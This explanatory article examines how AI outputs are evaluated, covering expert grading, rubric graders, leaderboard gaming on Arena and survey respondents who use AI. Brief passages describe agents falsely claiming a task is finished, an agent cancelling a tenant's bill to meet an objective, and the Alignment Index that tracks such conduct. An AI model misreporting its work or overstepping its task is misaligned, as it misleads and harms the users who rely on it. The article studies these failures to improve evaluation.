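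For the 220 tasks in the public set, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had made them. They also wrote down their reasons, which showed differences that a vote alone would have hidden. For example, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost to the human's work because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

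Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, where the professionals judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. So experts reward presentation too, though good layout is part of the job when making slides.

Each comparison took more than an hour. For every task, OpenAI took three outputs from each model and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, evaluating one model takes about a year of full-time work. But an hour is only a seventh of the time the average task took to complete, so the graders probably couldn't recheck every figure in a spreadsheet or every source in a legal memo.

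Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Some of the disagreement surely reflects reasonable differences in professional taste. But agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's, so experts judged less consistently as the models improved.

The blinding was also imperfect. Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, so graders could have recognized AI work and let their opinions about AI affect their grades.

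Scores have since risen well above those first results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a score of 84.9% for the new model on GDPval, again counting wins and ties. As scores approach 100%, comparison with one professional's work becomes less useful for judging which model is better. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested comparing new models with stronger models instead.

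The company Artificial Analysis now does that, with a panel of AI models in place of professionals. In its version of the test, the panel compares different models' work on the same 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score is uncertain by at least 25 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

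It is hard to know how closely such a ranking matches professionals' judgments. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on output from OpenAI's stronger models, and because it was based on GPT-5, it may have favoured work like its own. A panel of judges from several companies should reduce that bias, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

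According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version of the test was scaled so that human experts' work scored about 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on that version. The formula for Arena-style scores implies that GPT-5.5 would beat the professionals' work about 94% of the time, whereas OpenAI had published a figure of 84.9%, even counting ties. The gap is a reason for caution, but the comparison is rough because the two tests ran the model differently, and it doesn't prove that AI judges overrate AI work. Only new human grading could settle the question.

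### Experts who write the criteria

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model then checks each reply against the criteria, so physicians don't have to read every one. OpenAI reported that its grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' verdicts about as well as the physicians matched one another's.

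Once the physicians have written the criteria, an evaluator can reuse their expertise to test many models without consulting them again. The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations. In OpenAI's results from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, while GPT-5.5, released less than three months earlier, scored 49.5%.

A longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria, even if a worried patient would struggle to find the important sentence in it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* therefore adjusts both HealthBench scores for length.

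Nor do the criteria measure outcomes, such as whether the patient called the ambulance.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge outcomes even in their own work. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

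These developers were experts describing their own work, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the tool's benefits. But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare how long the work took with how long they imagined it would have taken otherwise. Waiting for an AI's answer may also feel easier than writing code, and people naturally mistake less effort for less time.

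The slowdown itself is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the data likely left out the tasks where AI helped most. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

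The gap of almost 40 points between belief and measurement in the first trial shows that answers to "Did this save you time?" reflect users' impressions. It doesn't show that people always overestimate AI's help, or that today's users are wrong by the same amount. To measure time saved, an evaluator needs to time the work and have a comparison group, which the second trial shows is getting harder to recruit.

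### Do written criteria help?

Criteria help raters by replacing one large judgment with several small ones. An adviser who can't tell whether the forty-page analysis is right may still be able to check whether it covers all six years and whether the yearly totals add up.

Someone still has to use judgment to decide which questions to ask, and an error that the list doesn't mention may not affect the score. Artificial Analysis' version of the company Harvey's benchmark of legal work now guards against one such error, invented material. Three AI judges mark each document against the list of criteria, and the document is also checked against its sources. A serious invention reduces the score to zero, even if the document satisfies every criterion.

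Graders also need access to the evidence. In AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests, models complete office projects from large collections of files. The AI judge that applies the criteria sees the finished work but not the files cited in it. Its instructions are to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". That is sensible for a judge that can't open the sources, but a precise citation would pass even if the cited page didn't support the claim. Human raters without the files would have the same problem.

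### Running the work

Running a program gives evidence that reading it cannot, but people who can run a program may still misjudge it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, yet they approved almost half of the wrong ones that the model wrote after training. They wrote a handful of easy tests, while the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, written by people without a time limit. Evaluators who run code rely on their choice of tests instead of their reading of the program. The SWE-bench audits found the same weakness in tests written by professionals, some of which rejected correct fixes.

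Problems with a numerical answer similarly rely on human judgment in the wording of the question and the expert's solution. Chandra and colleagues added specific values to questions whose answers would otherwise have been formulas, so that a program could compare numbers and nobody had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. This made marking almost mechanical, but the answer key could still be wrong. A later automated check found two questions that hadn't fully specified their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible.

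### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest remedy is in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a model or a person writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the last. The program rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the proof is.

In 2026, this method has verified results that would once have taken referees months to check. An internal version of GPT-5.5 found a proof of a longstanding fact about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before a certain pattern must appear, and Lean later confirmed the proof. AI solutions to two famous problems that Chandra and colleagues mention also come with formal proofs. One problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the other concerns percolation, the study of how connected paths form at random.

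When a computer checks a formal proof, people no longer need to judge the argument. They still need to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter. People also still have to decide whether the theorem is interesting.

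This method could check little of the work in GDPval. A lawyer could formalise the rule for calculating a notice period and have a program verify the date in the tenant's letter, but nobody can state as a theorem that a landlord will find the letter reasonable.

### Critiques written by AI

Another approach is to have a second model look for faults and show them to the rater. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported problems that didn't exist, though people working with the model reported fewer of these than it did alone.

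A related method, debate, has two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 on the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. The human judges couldn't read the passage, but they chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

It is encouraging that the debate judges often did better than Wen and colleagues' readers, who had the passage. An opponent with a reason to expose a false quotation plausibly protects the judge better than three minutes of searching. But the experiments differed in several ways, and nobody had trained the debaters on those readers' mistakes. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on such aids hasn't tested them on subtle errors that mislead people, which are the errors raters most need help with.

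A critique narrows the rater's job by pointing to a particular line or claim. The rater still has to decide whether the criticism is right and, if the critic finds nothing, how much weight to give that result. The *TheoPhysEval* rechecks worked in much the same way. Physicists used Astra's answers to see where to look, then determined which answers were right.

### What an agent leaves behind

When an agent works for hours, a rater may face a record of hundreds of steps and a positive summary. The rater can sometimes learn more by ignoring both and looking at what the agent changed.

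AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI agents in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 657 tasks. After each task, a program, rather than a person or an LLM judge, checks the state of the simulated accounts against two lists. One contains objectives the agent had to achieve, and the other contains guardrails, which are conditions that were met at the start and had to stay that way. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

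In the tenant's case, such a check might use the log to confirm that the agent sent one email to the landlord, set up six monthly payments of the right amount and sent nothing to anyone else. An agent that only claimed to have set up the payments would fail, however convincing its report, because the check doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

People still have to choose the objectives and guardrails, and the program can't detect damage they didn't anticipate. If no guardrail covered the tenant's other bills, an agent could cancel her electricity payment to fund the first instalment and still get full marks.

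Checks of this kind are easiest in a simulation, where the evaluator controls every account and knows what the agent was supposed to do. Records from real sessions are harder to interpret, because a user who accepts an agent's changes and closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up on checking them. If the evaluator counts every accepted change as a success, the score again measures approval. A more useful record would show whether the change was still in place a month later and whether anyone had to repair it.

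## Can developers or voters distort a public ranking?

Developers and voters can both distort a public ranking, usually by a few points. On Arena, a few points can change the order at the top. A developer can gain them without breaking a rule, by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result.

### Publishing only the best score

Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has a standard error of 10 points. Some versions will score above their true strength by chance. If the developer releases the top-scoring version and publishes only its score, a practice statisticians call selective disclosure, that score will be about 15 points too high on average.

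If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is

expected excess = standard error × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The first few extra versions therefore help most, and going from ten to fifty adds only another 7 points.

More votes reduce the excess. A standard error of 10 points takes about 1,200 votes per version, and four times as many votes would halve that error. Votes cast after the release also help, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to them. If the winning version collects another 1,200 votes and the site pools them with the old ones, the excess falls from 15 points to about 8, and after 10,800 new votes it falls to 1.5. A site could remove the excess at once by counting only votes cast after the release.

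In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true strengths also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version, and only half of that lead is luck. The other half will last, because voters do prefer that version. But the developer has chosen the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters, including any taste for long or flattering answers.

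### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies gain an advantage in this way. They audited 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also scraped about 5,800 battles in early 2025 to look for unreleased models. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and no academic lab had any.

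Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. Others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. LMArena's organisers, who replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, were defending their own product.

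It was public knowledge that LMArena let providers test models privately, but a reader of its policy would not have guessed that one company could have 27 models in testing. Singh and colleagues called the testing an undisclosed policy for preferred providers, and LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published lets providers test unreleased models anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a model early. It doesn't mention testing several versions at once, but LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future.

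It is harder to establish whether every provider had equal access. LMArena said any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all part of their own experiment, and say the company had never tested privately before. Cohere's case shows that a company could get private testing by asking, but not that other companies knew this. According to The Decoder, the organisers also said they tried to satisfy all requests "within our capacity", but outsiders can't check how they divide that capacity when it runs short.

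**How much does it inflate scores?** LMArena objected to a chart that showed a gain of 100 points. The researchers had drawn the chart's scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that width determined the gain. The paper's main simulation now uses simulated battles and gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary in the paper still mentions 100 points for ten. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive.

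The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena simulated identical submissions, so only luck could separate them. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, close to LMArena's figure. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and with 1,000 votes each, luck alone would produce only about 11. The rest would have to come from real differences between variants. LMArena is therefore right about the size of luck's effect and that it fades with new votes. But new votes won't remove the advantage of having tried 20 different models on Arena's voters. LMArena doesn't want to remove that advantage, because it argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

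Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But selective disclosure lets a provider benefit from such noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how Meta's 27 variants scored, so the benefit to Meta is unknown.

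Every battle sends a real user's prompt to two developers' models, so developers whose models appear more often can collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to them, while developers that relied on third-party hosts often had to request a 20% sample.

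LMArena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, and the paper puts their share at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena didn't deny showing some models more often, and said it favoured the best ones to improve the experience for users. Because Arena reweights the battles, appearing often doesn't raise a model's score directly, but it gives the developer more prompts to learn from.

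To test whether training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers had built from users' questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
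|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, going from 23.5% to 49.9% would close a gap of about 205 points. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment didn't measure performance on Arena. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings. LMArena's argument is stronger, because a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on similar prompts will do as well with voters as it does with GPT-4o, the judge in this experiment. The results show that Arena data helps a lot with Arena-like questions, but not how much it raises an Arena score.

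It is also unclear whether the gain was overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the patterns of one test without becoming better in general. The researchers cite the flat MMLU scores as evidence that it was, but a multiple-choice exam would hardly register better answers to open questions. Some memorising is possible, since 7.3% of the prompts sent in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, but that is too few to explain a doubled win rate. Learning what real users ask may well have made the model more useful to them.

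Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while its official list of retired models had 47. It had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. This can distort scores when users' questions change, because a retired model keeps the results it earned on the old questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the rest. The simulated models were extreme, though, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% of the time on the second. LMArena didn't dispute the count and agreed to mark retired models.

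### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model that LMArena had ranked differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena called the ranked version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policy.

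More votes could not have corrected this, because Arena's voters had judged a different model from the one a company would have downloaded if it chose Maverick for its rank.

Under the April 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score before launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The developer must also keep the model available to the site for at least 30 days. The rule relies heavily on the developer's honesty, but Arena keeps collecting votes after the release, so a large difference should eventually lower the model's score.

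### Which recommendations did Arena adopt?

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, fully meets one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every result, including those of private tests | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a model early | No |
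| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several variants, as far as the site has capacity | No |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | Arena can retire a model for its age or price, with no rule about equal rates | No |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments | Partly |
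| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

Arena chose to label scores rather than limit testing. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, its model's score was "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of every model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The newer label covers more models, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

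A label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena could correct it by dropping votes cast before the release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since the start of that month, though it gave no reason.

Publishing every private result would reveal developers' unfinished work and give readers scores for models they can't use. Publishing only the number of variants would avoid both problems and reveal very little. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could still estimate how much of it might be due to luck.

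Some newer rules go beyond the recommendations. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, which limits how much of the voters' time can go to private tests. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, so a developer can't withdraw the model when the early votes look bad.

### False votes and fragile ranks

Voters can distort a ranking too, and the leading models are so close that relatively few votes could change their order. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard in November had taken part in about 43,000 battles. If such a model won half of its battles, about 900 extra wins would add 7 points, the gap between first and second place. That is one in every 10,000 votes on the leaderboard. Closing the 1-point gap at the top of the software category would take about 125 extra wins. Deleting the same number of a model's losses would have nearly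 the same effect, so honest decisions about which votes to discard can also affect the ranking. For a new model with 1,000 votes, about 20 extra wins would add 7 points.

These figures are rough, and they assume that every false vote counts and favours the same model. Careless votes do much less harm because they don't all favour the same model. The confidence intervals don't account for deliberate false votes. But if two models with overlapping intervals swap places, it matters little to a reader who treats them as tied. It matters more when a company announces that its model is number one.

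Hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour one of them. LMArena's May 2025 policy also listed checks for automated traffic, a daily limit on votes from one network address, the removal of very common prompts, and a delay before each update so that staff could deal with problems first. LMArena added a filter for arbitrary voting patterns in September 2025. Members of a chat community could once vote on videos that other people had requested, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

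In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently across all its votes and reported that the rankings barely changed. This suggests that the ordinary bad votes the filters are meant to catch had little effect on the rankings, but false votes that look sincere could still distort them.

### Who pays for the ranking?

In 2024 the project's organisers said they relied on unconditional gifts of money and computing credits. The project became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses models using feedback from the site's users. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. The company raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation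 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Many of the customers are companies that Arena ranks. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of its evaluations.

In its defence, Arena says its business depends on being neutral, since nobody would trust the ranking if a lab could buy first place. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) presents the argument that even a nine-figure payment wouldn't be worth losing that trust. Arena also points to its blind public votes, its published ranking code, and the portion of its data that it releases.

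Critics still see a conflict of interest. TechCrunch points to it in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The research firm Sacra, in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, warns that even the appearance of influence could damage Arena, because the labs that pay for private tests also compete on the public leaderboard.

Arena's argument is convincing about the outright sale of ranks, which would probably be discovered and ruin the company, but it is weaker about small favours. Arena decides how often a model appears, when to retire it and whose private tests to fit in, and it could defend almost any single decision on practical grounds. Arena's concern for its reputation protects readers only from bias that somebody can detect, and a bias of a few points at the top would be hard to detect. The published data may also have become less useful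 for detecting bias. LMArena promised in May 2025 to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, while the 2026 policy promises only "a fraction of the data".

A customer could also gain an advantage without Arena favouring it. AI Evaluations includes samples of users' feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Arena says the service helps customers improve their products. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply human feedback for training. Singh and colleagues complained in 2025 that large developers were getting more of this data through the site. Now a developer can also buy some of it, learn what Arena's voters like and rise in the ranking, even if all the votes are sincere and the rules are applied fairly. A university lab that couldn't afford this data would fall behind even if its model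 was just as good for people other than Arena's voters.

Arena's conflict of interest matters more as it ranks models on more than voters' preferences. On October 8, 2026, it launched an Alignment Index, which tracks how often agents do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report a task as finished. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. OpenAI is an Arena customer, which doesn't make that order wrong, but a buyer who chooses an agent for its safety rank has more to lose from a biased result than someone choosing a chatbot to write letters.

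Outsiders could judge Arena's independence better if it published the names of its customers and the number of private tests each had run. They could then check whether models from paying companies appear more often or stay on the site longer than other models with similar scores. Until then, buyers can compare Arena's ranking with that of a site with different funding, such as the French government's Compar:IA, while allowing for differences between the two sites' voters.

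## What happens when respondents use AI to answer?

When respondents use AI to answer, an evaluator pays for human judgment and gets a model's judgment instead, usually without knowing it. Suppose the evaluator hires housing advisers to compare letters from models A and B. One adviser pastes both letters into a chatbot and submits its choice as her own. Another "adviser" is a program set up to collect the fee. A third adviser is honest, but the evaluator's form shows him a chatbot's preference before he reads the letters, and he tends to go along with it. All three responses look like human votes in the evaluator's spreadsheet. Unlike false votes on a leaderboard, they can distort the result even when nobody is trying to make a particular model win.

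How much AI answers distort a comparison between two models depends on which chatbot respondents use. Suppose advisers who read the letters split evenly between models A and B, but 30% of the votes come from a chatbot. If the chatbot favours neither model, A still gets 50%. If the chatbot runs on model A and picks A's letters 80% of the time, A gets 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80%, or 59%. A study with about 325 votes would then have a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant win for A. When advisers do prefer one model, even a neutral chatbot's votes shrink the margin, just as raters' accidental choices do.

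### Workers who paste in an answer

Two early estimates of AI use by respondents come from summarising medical research, a task that suits chatbots well. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on new summaries from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific.

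Later studies used other evidence of AI use. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants whether they used AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared participants' keystrokes with the text they submitted. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, counted respondents to a survey about drones who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted using AI.

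| Study | Participants | Evidence | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | 44 on MTurk | Classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | 168 on Prolific | Classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | About 800 on Prolific | Self-report | 34% had used it for open-ended questions |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, May–July 2025 | 928 on Prolific | Keystrokes | About 9% |
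| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | 50 on Prolific | Pasting and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | 49 on MTurk | Pasting and self-report | 84% |

The table doesn't show that AI use on Prolific fell after 2023. The studies used different methods and different tasks, and summarising an abstract is more tedious than giving an opinion. The keystroke study also took steps to deter AI use. The 8% represents only four people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be due to chance, though some MTurk workers may have claimed to use AI because they were clicking at random.

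Self-report probably misses many respondents who use AI. In a second Prolific experiment in July 2023, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants did, although the researchers suspected five of them.

These estimates all cover written answers. A vote takes one click, so a lazy rater can guess faster than she can paste two letters into a chatbot. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. If they are right, AI is more likely to affect consultations, raters' written reasons and experts' reference answers than to affect simple votes.

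In those uses, a well-written answer can still mislead. The summaries that the 2023 classifier attributed to AI kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones, but they were more alike. In the drone survey, people who apparently wrote their own answers were nearly three times as likely as the other respondents to want operators to delete their data. A developer consulting the public could therefore miss a common concern if respondents use AI.

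### Programs that pose as participants

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI program could pass 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the recruitment company CloudResearch and others have confirmed that such programs pass these checks about as often as typical participants.

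That leaves open how many programs take part in real surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its checks flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on each of the other platforms. Even the flagged answers looked more like the work of scripted bots than of chatbots. They were poor, whereas three current chatbots tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

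Prolific funded that study, employs two of its authors and built the detector. In testing, the detector correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood, who declined to join the study, objected that outsiders can't check the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that he withheld his own code, and argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific.

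Both objections are reasonable. The low counts are the best evidence available, but a detector that recognises known programs may miss ones built to avoid detection. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Even a few people who each run many accounts could affect the results, because fifty accounts that answer with the same model give the evaluator fifty nearly identical opinions.

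### Honest raters who see a suggestion first

Evaluators sometimes introduce AI themselves by having a model label each item and asking people to correct the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this practice with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw a model's suggestions.

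Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because the form also asked whether the suggestions had helped. But they felt more confident. Working alone, they had chosen 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, and this rose to 81–87% when they could see the suggestions, whether or not the form disclosed that they came from AI.

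Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it averaged 0.47 against the labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On one label, for health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

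The circularity works like this:

1. The model labels the items.
2. People see its labels and accept most of them, including some they would not have chosen themselves.
3. The evaluator treats the people's labels as the correct answers.
4. The evaluator grades the model against those answers, so the model earns credit for agreeing with itself.

Suppose advisers working alone would mark 100 letters "send" or "rewrite", and models A and B would each match them on 60. If the advisers see A's labels first and adopt them on 25 of the 40 letters where they would have disagreed, A's score rises to 85. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B matched the advisers' original labels on about 15 of those 25 letters and missed the other 10. With the labels switched, B misses those 15 and matches the other 10, so its score falls to about 55. A model that made exactly the same errors as A would also rise to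 85.

Different models resemble each other to some degree. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against labels from people who worked alone. An evaluator who takes suggestions from one company's model while testing another's therefore reduces the problem but may not remove it.

High agreement among raters doesn't show that their answers are reliable if they have all seen the same AI suggestions. When the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five annotators endorsed 38% of them, compared with 8% when people worked without AI.

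Some of the movement may have been an improvement, since it is easy to overlook one of 20 labels. The excerpts had no independent answer key, so the experiment can't distinguish better labels from deference to the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports, a task with right answers. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

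A simple remedy is to record the person's judgment before showing the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. Its model still caught some examples that people had overlooked. An evaluator can grade the model against the first judgments and use the later corrections to look for human mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends having people set the criteria and a model apply them.

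### Keeping AI out

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat, especially if the form also makes it inconvenient. In the July 2023 experiment on Prolific, asking directly and showing the text as an image together cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Blocking copy and paste worked about as well as the image. But when Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and at least 27% still seemed to use AI. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use.

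Supervised sessions are much stronger protection, because someone can watch the adviser read the letters and choose, but they are expensive and limit the study to people who can attend. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cheaper approach: recruit widely for a first study, then invite back only those who gave high-quality data. However, selecting people for the best answers could favor chatbot users, because participants in the keystroke study who had apparently outsourced their answers outperformed the others.

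Identity checks can stop one operator from posing as many people. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) lists live checks of identity documents among Prolific's safeguards. Other tests use tasks that are easy for people. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 Prolific participants passed a visual test, in about 11 seconds on average. But a real person who passes either kind of check can still give the next question to a chatbot.

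### Looking for traces

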